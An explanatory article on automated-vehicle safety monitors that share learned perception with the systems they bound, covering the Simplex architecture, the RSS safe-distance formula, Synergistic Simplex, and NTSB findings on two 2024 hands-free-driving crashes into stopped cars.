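# Safety monitors that depend on the same learned perception they are meant to bound

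## What a safety monitor does and where it gets its picture of the world

A safety monitor is a component that checks a more complex system as it runs and overrides it when it is about to break a safety limit. In a road vehicle, the complex system is the software that steers, accelerates and brakes, with or without a supervising driver. The monitor is usually far smaller, and may do little more than compare the gap to the vehicle ahead with a minimum distance and brake when the gap is too short. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision appears imminent, is a familiar example.

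A safety monitor needs information about what is on the road. Modern vehicles get much of it from neural networks that turn camera images and other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. A monitor that relies on the same networks as the software it checks cannot react to an object those networks fail to detect, however carefully engineers built and tested the monitor.

### From the sensors to the brakes

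*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides the work of an automated vehicle into sensing, planning and acting. In sensing, neural networks convert raw data from cameras, radar and lidar into a description of the car's surroundings. The description includes each vehicle and pedestrian, with its position, size, speed and acceleration, as well as lanes, traffic lights and obstacles such as an animal or a fallen mattress. The conversion from raw data to description is learned perception, and the part of the description that covers road users and obstacles is the object list. The planner uses the description to choose a path and a speed, every 100 milliseconds in Mobileye's case. A controller turns that choice into commands for the steering, engine and brakes. Since the planner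 works only from the description, an object missing from the list does not affect its decisions.

A camera records brightness and colour with enough resolution to detect objects at long range, and its images show details such as lane markings and the colour of a traffic light. But an image is flat, so software has to estimate distances, which is harder in low sun or bad weather. Radar emits radio waves and times their echoes to measure distance. The change in each echo's frequency shows how fast the object is approaching or receding. Radar works well in bad weather, though irrelevant metal objects can interfere with it. Lidar sweeps laser pulses across the scene and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points with measured three-dimensional positions. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect it, and reflections from particles in the air can look like an obstacle.

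These instruments produce only pixels, echoes and points. Software derives the statement "stationary car in this lane, 116 metres ahead" from that data. A stopped car can therefore leave a clear trace in the raw data and still be missing from the software's object list.

A channel is one complete route from sensing to a statement about the world or a command to the vehicle, so a system with three types of sensor does not necessarily have three channels. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, describes the traditional design as merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel. Overlapping fields of view give redundancy, but the software needs all three inputs, so mud on the camera lens may be enough to spoil the result.

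### A simple part that bounds a complex one

The idea behind many safety monitors is older than today's learned perception. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and engineers call the design the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) described it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Simplex belongs to a family of designs called runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as the basis for protecting systems with learned parts while they operate.

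Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove a slow program correct but not a fast, complicated one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, and a small verified component checks whether the result is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program overruns its time, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does. For driving, it matters a great deal that the verified component also prevents the fast program from changing, adding or deleting items, so the check always covers the complete list.

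In control systems, there is often no way to establish whether a command is correct, so the monitor makes a weaker check that the command would leave the machine in a state the simple controller can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. A sophisticated controller normally flies the aircraft, but it should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a secondary controller can manage. The secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 with more than 25 years of service.

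The complex part can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system that did not depend on the pilot's senses for its information then recovered the aircraft by levelling the wings and pulling up.

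Hobbs and colleagues write such a mechanism as a function that takes the state of the system, x, and the command proposed by the main controller, and outputs the command that reaches the machine. For a car, x includes positions and speeds. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph is unsafe even though it hasn't hit anything, because it cannot stop in time. A monitor therefore has to keep the car inside a safety envelope, the set of distances, speeds and actions from which it can still avoid a collision.

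A safety monitor's checks start from the true state x, which is not directly available in a car. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception module h that produces an observation y = h(x, e) from x and the environmental conditions e. The controller has to work with y. If the monitor also uses y, an error in h affects both the controller and the monitor.

Sha requires engineers to verify, among other things, that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple component. Read strictly, this excludes a monitor that takes its object list from an unverified neural network. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, states that safety certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using such output. Designers might want to use it anyway because, according to the paper, simple monitors have limited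 performance, and an independent one can restrict the car considerably even when the neural networks are working well. The paper's design lets the safety layer use selected learned outputs, such as lane boundaries, under conditions derived from a graph of which functions depend on which.

Each part's integrity level, a grade defined in a safety standard, determines how rigorously engineers must develop it. For road vehicles the standard is ISO 26262 and the grades are the Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. The grade for a hazard depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the people involved could still control the outcome. Aviation has comparable levels, and Sha cites a flight guidance system with only Level C certification that steers an autopilot with Level A, the highest. A similar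 arrangement is attractive in cars, with a small monitor given a high grade, subject to the rules on splitting a safety requirement between elements (decomposition). But these grades address hardware failures and software bugs, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a vehicle with neither can still crash because of an unsafe driving decision. An ASIL D computer can also run its program correctly and still receive an incomplete object list.

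### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in the same 2017 paper. It gives mathematical form to five common-sense principles, beginning with the duty not to hit someone from behind. For a car that follows another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap d is:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B))

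| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | speed of the following car | 33.5 m/s (75 mph) |
| u | speed of the car in front | 0 |
| ρ | response time of the following car | 0.5 s |
| a | greatest acceleration of the following car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | least braking that the following car applies after the response time | 6 m/s² |
| B | hardest braking expected of the car in front | not needed, since u = 0 |

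The formula describes a worst case in which the car in front brakes at B immediately, while the following car accelerates at a for the whole response time ρ and only then brakes at b. The following car travels vρ + ½aρ² while responding and (v + aρ)² / (2b) while braking; the car in front travels u² / (2B) before it stops. Because B is larger than b, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have come to rest, so it is enough to rule out a collision at those two moments. Hasuo (2022) states this as a theorem and gives a full proof in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

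In the example, a car at 75 mph (33.5 m/s) approaches a stationary one. During the half-second response it covers 16.75 m, plus 0.25 m from the acceleration, and reaches 34.5 m/s. Braking from that speed at 6 m/s² takes another 99.2 m, so the safe distance is about 116 m. If the car in front were also moving at 33.5 m/s and would brake at no more than 8 m/s², the required gap would be much shorter, about 46 m, because the front car's own stopping distance is subtracted.

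The result depends heavily on the parameters. With the example values Hasuo quotes, a shorter response time of 0.3 s but gentler braking of 4 m/s², the distance for the same stopped car is about 155 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) identifies this dependence as a serious practical difficulty, because road and vehicle conditions vary so widely that it is hard to guarantee safety without restricting the car too much.

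The monitor applies the rule in a loop, comparing d with the measured gap to each object in the list. While the gap is longer than d, the planner may choose any acceleration or braking within the assumed limits. Once the gap is too short, the car must brake at b or harder after the response time, and keep doing so until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. If several objects limit the car's acceleration, the strictest limit applies.

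### The same rule with the stopped car missing

If the stopped car is missing from the object list but still on the road, the monitor has no pair of vehicles to apply the formula to, so it computes no d and sets no limit on acceleration. The planner uses the same list and proposes to continue at 75 mph, and the monitor allows the command. The formula is still correct and the proof still holds. In Sha's sorting system, the verified component prevented the unverified program from deleting items, but this monitor can't prevent the omission because the unverified perception component writes the list.

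A missed detection can cause a collision even if perception later reports the car. If perception first reports it at 60 m, then under the same worst-case assumptions the vehicle travels 17 m before it starts braking, and the remaining 43 m slows it only to about 26 m/s (58 mph) at impact. An inaccurate measurement is easier to deal with. An error of 5 percent at 116 m is about 6 m, and a designer can allow for it by adding distance to the calculation, as Weast suggests, but this does not help when the object is missing from the list.

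Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that their driving policy will not cause accidents for which the car is to blame, but they state that such accidents might still happen through hardware failure, software failure or a sensing mistake. They design the planner on the assumption that the sensing state "faithfully represents the world around us", and take up sensing errors afterwards. The error at issue here is what they call a "safety-critic miss", in which the sensing system classifies a dangerous situation as not dangerous, so nothing triggers the required response.

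RSS includes a rule for road users out of view, but the rule does not cover unobstructed objects that perception misses. It requires a car to allow for what might be hidden behind a building or a parked vehicle, within reasonable assumptions about speed and behaviour. An object counts as exposed, rather than hidden, from the first moment that nothing blocks the line between it and the car. A stopped car on an open, straight road is exposed long before the approaching car reaches the safe distance, so the precautions for hidden objects do not apply even if perception misses it.

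Weast concludes that if nothing else in the vehicle fails and other road users behave within the assumed limits, only sensing failures could lead to an incident. This fairly describes what RSS achieves, but it also means that all the remaining risk is in perception, where the proof does not help. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) argues that the industry needs an adequate counterpart to RSS for perception, because a missed detection leads the planning side to assume a safe state when the actual one is unsafe.

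The omission extends beyond RSS. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a review of guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems, found that safety guarantees rest mainly on assumptions about the mathematical model, and that only a small portion of their assumptions concern perception. Strauss and Mitsch address when a proof applies by generating runtime checks that compare measured values with the behaviour the model allows. But these checks also need measurements of the other car, and there are none if perception has missed it.

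Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a remedy outside the formula, which is to build several sensing sub-systems, each engineered independently and on a different technology, and to treat a situation as safe only if a majority of them classify it as safe. How much this helps depends on how rarely the sub-systems miss the same object. They support their assumption about how rarely this happens by reasoning about the sensors, without measurements.

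Anyone who builds or assesses a monitor has to identify what it shares with the perception it is supposed to bound, restore an independent view of the road where possible, and show how much independence the change restored. A separate sensor alone is not enough. The monitor in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) works from raw lidar scans and decides on emergency stops by its own rules, so an object missing from the main system's list can still trigger the brakes. But the monitor takes the planned trajectory from the main system. In tests with a static obstacle at the outer edge of the monitored corridor, one of the three methods for defining the search region often missed the obstacle, and another detected it too late.

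## Tracing what the monitor shares with the perception it checks

An engineer can find out how independent a monitor is by tracing each of its inputs back to the sensors. The result is a dependency graph, in which each node is a function, a sensor or a stored file, and arrows lead from a node to whatever needs its output. A node is shared if arrows lead from it both to the monitor and to the perception that the monitor should bound. The procedure has four steps:

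1. List everything the monitor reads while it runs, including less obvious inputs such as the car's own speed, the planned path and the time stamps on the data.
2. For each input, find the function that produces it and the inputs of that function. Continue until the trail reaches a sensor or something fixed before the drive, such as a calibration file or the weights of a neural network.
3. Mark every shared node.
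4. Suppose that each marked node is wrong in the most harmful way, and work out what the monitor would do.

Tracing a monitor's inputs back to the sensors can reveal ordinary processing steps that remove objects. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes TransFuser++, a network that drives a simulated car from camera and lidar data. To remove the road surface, the software deletes every lidar point less than 0.2 m above the ground before the network receives the scan. A monitor that used the same filtered scan could not detect debris lower than 0.2 m either, even though no neural network had processed its input.

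The question in step 4 has a formal counterpart. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes an extension of RSS that compares the control actions the rules permit in the scene as perceived with those they permit in a reference scene. An action permitted only in the perceived scene is a potential safety risk. If the stopped car is missing from the object list, "continue at 75 mph" is such an action. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) applies similar reasoning while the car drives. Once a separate check has detected a perception failure, the method constructs a plausible alternative scene and compares the risk of the motion plan in both. It rates the failure by how much it endangers the plan, regardless of how serious the error looks.

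The table below uses a typical car as an example. The car's monitor applies the RSS safe distance to the main system's object list and uses lane boundaries to decide which objects are in the car's path.

| Shared node | Effect on the monitor of a wrong value | How an object can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Object list | An error in position or speed makes the gap look longer or the safe distance shorter than it is | The list omits a stopped car, so the monitor has no gap to check |
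| Tracker, which links detections over time | A wrong speed estimate changes the safe distance | The tracker drops a detected object or never confirms it |
| Shared network backbone, the layers that several outputs use | Distances or sizes are wrong for many objects at once | The backbone's output contains too little trace of an unfamiliar object for any later layer to report it |
| Lane estimate | A small shift causes needless braking for a car in the next lane | A large shift assigns a stopped car to the next lane, and the monitor ignores it |
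| Localisation, the car's estimate of its own position and heading | Everything taken from a map shifts by the same error | A lane boundary from the map ends up on the wrong side of the object |
| Calibration, the stored position and angle of each sensor | A tilt error changes distances estimated from camera images | A sideways error of 1 degree moves a car 116 m ahead by 2 m, perhaps into the next lane |
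| Clock | An error of 50 milliseconds at 75 mph changes a gap by 1.7 m | Software discards good measurements as out of date |
| Training data and labels | Distances are biased for rare types of vehicle | Networks never learn to report a kind of object that nobody labelled |
| Sensor | Noise changes the measured gap | Dirt, glare or a dead unit removes the object from the data |

The failure in the tracker row occurred in the fatal collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020, *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never determined that she was crossing the road.

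Training data is easy to leave off a dependency graph because no signal flows from it during the drive. In one of Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, TransFuser++ scored 70 out of 100 in towns missing from its training data, and 90 after they added those towns. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.63 to 0.18 per kilometre, with the same sensors and architecture. A second network trained on the same towns as the first would probably share much of its weakness in unfamiliar towns.

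An arrow also does not show how heavily a function relies on an input. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, adapted TransFuser++ to harder scenarios, including roadworks that force the car into the oncoming lane. The car failed to return to its own lane once the traffic cones had left the camera image, although they were still visible in the lidar data. The network received both inputs but apparently relied on the camera in this situation, so lidar did not compensate for the camera as two arrows might suggest.

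### Wrong values and absent objects

The table separates the two because extra distance can make up for a wrong value but not for an absent object. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, calculate how much distance to add. Their method widens the RSS envelope until the probability that it is still too small stays below a chosen risk threshold. For a single gap, the condition is

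P(d_true > d_applied) ≤ β

where d_true is the safe distance that perfect information would give, d_applied is the distance the monitor enforces, and β is the accepted risk. In a simulated highway merge, they found that the method let them trade safety against performance through the choice of risk level.

Suppose the car from the earlier example, at 75 mph, follows a vehicle whose estimated speed is 20 m/s. With the same parameters and a maximum braking of 8 m/s² for the vehicle in front, the safe distance is 91 m. If the speed estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the designer can allow for this error by using 16 m/s, two standard deviations below the estimate. This increases the safe distance by 9 m, to 100 m, and leaves about a 2.3 percent chance that the vehicle is slower than 16 m/s.

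To cover a vehicle that perception missed with a margin, the monitor would have to assume that an unreported car might be standing anywhere in the lane, including directly ahead, and the car it monitors could never move. The 2021 review describes another measure of the harm that uncertain perception can cause. The measure's developers had applied it to uncertainty about a road user's class, but extending it to uncertainty about whether an object exists remained future work.

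Late detection falls between these cases. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports simulations in which a parked ambulance partly blocked the view on a rainy night. Detection confidence rose and then dropped, and the delay left the car too little room to react safely. A designer who can prove an upper limit on the delay can add it to the response time in the RSS formula. One extra second raises the safe distance to a stopped car from 116 m to about 164 m. Without a proven limit, the designer has to treat a late detection as a missed one.

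A large enough position error has the same effect as a missed detection. Jha and colleagues give the example of a sensor that displaces every object 10 feet to the left, which they class as a measurement fault because the objects are still in the model. American highway lanes are typically 12 feet wide, so a stopped car in the monitored lane would appear mostly in the next one, and a monitor that checks only the vehicle's own lane would let it drive on. The lane estimate, localisation and calibration therefore need the same scrutiny as the object detector.

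### Sharing the world model on purpose

Jha and colleagues argue that some monitors should share the main system's perception. They divide an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to plan. Conventional software can check whether a planned action is safe given the model, even if machine learning produced the plan. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is one of their examples of such a check. With the check in place, the safety argument depends mainly on the accuracy of the model.

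They distinguish an independent monitor, which uses its own sensing and largely ignores the main system's plan, from an integrated monitor, which evaluates that plan several steps ahead. They endorse independent monitors for last-second protection such as emergency braking, and for checking that the car is in conditions it was designed for. But an independent monitor can do harm when it is used to check the whole plan. For example, if the planner moves the car over to leave extra room for a cyclist, a simple lane-keeping function might steer it back towards the cyclist.

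An integrated monitor needs its own detailed model or access to the main system's. A separate model built with conventional software will probably be less accurate than the learned one and cause false alarms. If it were just as good, the main system could have used it instead. Building the separate model with machine learning repeats the original problem, and the duplicate is expensive and probably less well developed and tested than the main system. Jha and colleagues therefore let the integrated monitor use the main system's model, or a variant built from much the same sensors and software, and concentrate on making that model trustworthy.

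The model need not be exact, but it must be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model is also safe in the world. A model with an imaginary car behind a truck meets this requirement because the extra car only makes the planner more careful, but a model that omits a real car does not.

To keep the model accurate, the architecture reverses the usual direction of perception. Software uses the current model to predict what each sensor should report next, then compares the prediction with the actual report. It makes a small correction when the difference is small, but a large difference means that a sensor or its interpretation is faulty, the model is wrong, or something unexpected has happened on the road, and a slower reasoning component then decides how to respond. For instance, if the camera suddenly reports a bicycle where the model has a van, this component can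 use the rule that bicycles may not use the freeway to infer that the camera has detected a picture of a bicycle on the van's rear door.

The comparison fails when perception consistently misses the same kind of object. If perception never reports red cars, the model contains none, the software predicts none, and the sensors appear to confirm the prediction. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose to exclude such systemic faults during development by having engineers compare the constructed model with the simulated world over a few million miles of simulated driving. They suggest that an unrecognised obstacle might still reveal itself by hiding objects that the model already contains, as an overturned truck would. On an empty road, a stopped car may hide no such object. The simulation can only expose failures to detect objects that someone included in it. The paper is conceptual,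 with no mathematics or case study, so it gives no measure of how often its method would catch a missed obstacle.

### Letting the monitor use some learned outputs

Bansal and colleagues take a middle position in Synergistic Simplex. Their monitor, the safety layer, uses geometry to find obstacles in lidar data, as in their earlier design, Perception Simplex. That design treated its whole field of view as the car's path and stopped fully for any critical obstacle, so it often stopped for harmless objects at the side. Knowing where the lanes are would prevent many of these stops, but a neural network supplies the lane boundaries. Bansal and colleagues examine which learned outputs the safety layer can accept without losing its protection against missed obstacles.

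Their answer starts from a dependency graph in which each arrow carries the probability that a fault passes along it. Information flows in one direction, without loops, and every path ends at the function that decides what the car does. The authors sort all learned functions by their relation to the learned obstacle detector:

- A function is upstream if a path of arrows leads from it to the obstacle detector.
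- A function is downstream if a path leads from the obstacle detector to it.
- A function is independent if no path connects the two in either direction.

Lane detection counts as independent because it does not use the obstacle detector's output, and the obstacle detector does not use the lanes. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer once that layer uses the lanes. The probability of an unsafe action is then:

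| Faulty functions | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Obstacle detection only | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

The zeros in the middle row are the safety guarantee, and using the lanes does not change them. They depend on the sensors working, obstacles being stationary or moving away, and the geometric detector operating within its verified limits. In the bottom row, f₂f₃ replaces f₂ because a missed obstacle gets past the safety layer only if the lane fault has also corrupted that layer.

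The paper describes the added risk in the bottom row as marginal, but the size of that risk depends on f₃. With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the probability of an unsafe action when both functions fail is 0.91 without a monitor, 0.10 with Perception Simplex and about 0.51 with Synergistic Simplex. If f₃ were 1, the safety layer would give no protection when both functions fail.

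Bansal and colleagues forbid the safety layer from using upstream functions, because a fault that makes the obstacle detector miss something could then disable the safety layer too. Under Perception Simplex, the probability of an unsafe action in this situation is zero. If the safety layer used the faulty function, the probability would be the chance that the fault reaches the safety layer multiplied by the chance that a missed obstacle leads to an unsafe action. Any positive value breaks the guarantee. Bansal and colleagues also exclude downstream functions, because a link back from them would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

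The safety layer uses the lane boundaries to divide the road into three zones. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther out. It can also send the planner the location of a missed obstacle and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes.

The authors tested the zones in CARLA, a driving simulator, with TransFuser++ as the learned system. They recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, which reproduced the behaviour of a car that had failed to detect it. There was no other traffic, the weather was clear, and each configuration ran ten times. With the obstacle in the car's lane, TransFuser++ alone collided in every run. Both versions with a safety layer stopped before the obstacle every time, which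 ended the run.

When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, the car never collided. TransFuser++ on its own reached the destination in all ten runs, taking 10.5 seconds on average. Perception Simplex reached it once, and Synergistic Simplex reached it seven times in about 15 seconds each. The lane information thus removed most of the needless stops.

TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions to replan, so the replanning link was tested separately in nuPlan, a simulator for planning software. With an obstacle in its lane, the car reached its destination in 29 of 39 runs (74 percent), because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. No experiment combined the two links in one vehicle.

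### The common ancestor in TransFuser++

The definition of independence rules out a path between lane detection and obstacle detection in either direction, but it allows a third function to feed both. Bansal and colleagues allow the two functions to use the same sensor data and assume that sensors do not fail. They also state that lane and obstacle detection are independent in TransFuser++. Its published architecture satisfies their definition, but the two outputs share far more than sensors.

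TransFuser++ builds on TransFuser, a network that fuses camera and lidar data (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022). One part processes the camera image, another processes the lidar scan, and the two exchange intermediate results at several stages. Together they form the encoder. Small output modules all use the encoder's result to produce depth estimates, a labelled camera image, a labelled top-down map of the surroundings, boxes around objects, and the car's path and speed.

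The labelled map has 11 classes, including vehicles, pedestrians and two kinds of lane marking. The labelled camera image has seven, including vehicles and lane markings. Whether the lane boundaries come from the map or the image, the output module that produces them also labels vehicles. The object boxes come from a different module, but it depends on the same encoder.

Training makes the outputs more interdependent. Jaeger and colleagues first trained the encoder on all the perception tasks at once, then trained the whole network, including the driving outputs. When they froze the encoder after the first stage, the driving score fell from 54 to 44. Letting every task adjust the shared layers improved the driving, but it also made the lane and obstacle outputs depend on the same weights. Zimmerlin and colleagues made minimal changes to the architecture in their later version.

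The encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector, so the paper's rule forbids the safety layer from using it directly. But the lane module computes the lane boundaries from the encoder's output, so a fault in the encoder can reach the safety layer through those boundaries, which the rule was meant to prevent. The guarantee for independent functions still formally holds, because it applies only when lane detection is correct. Its practical value depends on how often lane detection is correct when the obstacle detector has missed something, and a shared encoder could make that less likely.

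Low sun on a wet road, for instance, might degrade the encoder's output enough that TransFuser++ misses a stopped car and misplaces the lane boundary. The geometric detector still finds the car in the lidar data, but the safety layer uses the misplaced boundary to decide which lane the car is in. It therefore places the car in the adjacent lane and releases the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked.

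Bansal and colleagues reply to the general worry about lane faults that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like a car with faulty brakes. Their formula gives the added risk when both functions fail as f₂f₃(1 − f₁). Unless f₂ or f₃ is zero, this risk vanishes only if f₁ = 1, meaning that every lane fault leads to an unsafe action by itself, so their reply fully answers the worry only in that case. Many lane faults are less serious. A boundary that is wrong 100 m ahead in a bend may not affect the steering for several seconds but still cause the system to assign a stopped car to the wrong lane.

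The CARLA experiments could not reveal this problem. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying recorded commands, which left the encoder undisturbed, and they assumed correct lane boundaries throughout. It is therefore unknown how often the two outputs fail together in TransFuser++. Delcore (2026), in *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, argues that existing safety assessments do not capture how degraded perception spreads through end-to-end networks of this kind.

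A stricter definition would call a learned output independent only if it shares no unverified ancestor, such as a network or training data, with the monitored function. The lane output of TransFuser++ would fail that test. Lane boundaries from a separate network would pass if the two networks also had different training data. Alternatively, the safety layer could calculate the strip of road that the car will cover at its current speed and steering angle, and brake for any obstacle in that strip regardless of the lane estimate. Lane boundaries would then only soften the response to obstacles outside that strip.

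## How shared perception fails: crashes into stopped vehicles

A crash in San Antonio, Texas, closely resembled the example of a car approaching a stationary one at 75 mph. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph, and two people died. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. Both also had automatic emergency braking (AEB) switched on, but it did not brake in either car.

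The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined both crashes. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes a record of what the Philadelphia car's perception software reported every fifth of a second before the impact. Such records are rare, and this one shows where the software lost the stopped car.

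### Why stopped cars are hard for radar

Radar is good at separating objects by speed. If a car at 75 mph comes up behind one doing 60 mph, the gap closes at 15 mph, and hardly anything else in view approaches at that rate. A stopped car approaches at 75 mph, but so do road signs, guard rails and bridges, so their echoes all have nearly the same frequency shift.

The software then has to separate stopped cars from bridges and signposts by direction, and the angles are small. From 116 m away, a bridge 5 m above the sensor is about 2.5 degrees higher than a car in the lane below it, and a signpost one lane over is less than 2 degrees to the side. A radar that cannot resolve such angles may place the bridge in the lane.

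A system that braked for every such echo would brake hard with the road ahead clear and other traffic close behind. Designers therefore tend either to discard echoes from objects that have never moved or to wait until the camera confirms that the object is a vehicle. Ford used the first approach in its cruise control and something like the second in its AEB.

According to the NTSB, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle when travelling above 65 mph, even if it has detected the vehicle. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the limit applies to a car that stopped before it came into range but not to one that brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it. Ford said it chose this design because the system can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and is more likely to pick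 a wrong target at long range. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. Automotive Dive, reporting on a separate federal inquiry, gives the threshold as 62 mph. Both Fords were travelling well above either speed, so the cruise control would not have braked however clearly the sensors had detected the stopped vehicles.

That left AEB, which had no such cut-off. According to the manual, vehicle detection works up to the car's maximum speed. But AEB brakes only when the combined output of radar and camera reaches the highest confidence level on a scale from 0 to 5. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect current radar-camera systems to reach that level when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

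The forward radar and camera feed one fusion function, which supplies both the cruise control and automatic emergency braking (AEB). This arrangement is common because the sensors are already in the car and a second set costs money. AEB has its own decision rule and sends its own command to the brakes, but it relies on the same perception as the cruise control. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false braking, but a miss by either sensor can be enough to prevent a response.

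### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone on Interstate 95, where the speed limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis travelling ahead of the Ford swerved around both stopped cars. The table compares the fusion record with the Elantra's approximate position, calculated from the Ford's speed.

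| Time before impact | What radar-camera fusion reported | Distance to the Elantra |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right, probably the Genesis | 64 to 57 m |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | 51 to 19 m |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 | 13 m |
| 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 | 6 m |

The system requested a collision warning between the last of these entries and the impact. The NTSB could not establish whether the driver received the warning, which would have come too late anyway.

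The camera software never reported a threat, and its checks for a blocked lens showed nothing unusual. But the module also saved a few still images, and the one from a second before impact, only 120 by 160 pixels, shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead with what appears to be a person standing beside it. The camera had therefore captured the scene, but the software did not identify a threat in it. The image does not prove that detection was easy, because an investigator who knows where to look has an advantage over the software. The person would not have triggered the brakes either, because Ford's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph.

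Since the camera had found nothing, the NTSB infers that the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar, and that the system may not have treated a radar signal alone as sufficient for emergency braking. The distances suggest that the confidence threshold did not cause the crash, and that a lower one would have achieved very little so late. Under the assumptions in the NTSB's own example of emergency braking, a deceleration of 1 g and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force, a car that started to brake at 15 m (49 feet) would still have hit the Elantra at about 65 mph. If it had started at 100 feet, a second before impact, it would have slowed to roughly 50 mph. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was 209 feet away and needed about 190 feet to stop, so a reliable detection a second and a half earlier might have saved two lives.

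The record supports only limited conclusions, for three reasons. When fusion detects nothing, the module fills in "moving" as the default vehicle type, so this entry is not evidence that the software mistook the Elantra for moving traffic. The system tracks several objects at once, but the module stores only the lead vehicle in the Ford's lane, so the system could have been tracking the Elantra without recording it while the Genesis was the lead vehicle. Because the record begins two seconds before impact, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes or how long it had hidden the stopped cars. With nothing in the way, the road geometry allowed a view of at least 524 feet, about five seconds at the Ford's speed.

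### An easier scene with a poorer record

The Honda in San Antonio should have been easier to detect. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, but the NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind that car, so the Honda did not suddenly come into view. Police video and a laboratory examination of a bulb indicated that at least some of the Honda's rear lights were on.

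The module that recorded the fusion data in Philadelphia recorded nothing in San Antonio. Ford suggested that the crash had cut its power. Two other modules survived and showed that AEB was enabled but that the car never requested it. The NTSB takes the missing request to mean that the system detected no hazard. But the airbag module in the Philadelphia car recorded the same two values, although fusion had reported the stationary car at the end, with zero confidence. The software in San Antonio may therefore have missed the Honda entirely, or detected it with too little confidence to request braking.

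For an investigator this difference matters a good deal, and four items of data are needed to settle it:

- whether AEB was switched on
- whether it requested braking
- what each sensor and the fusion function reported, with times and confidence levels
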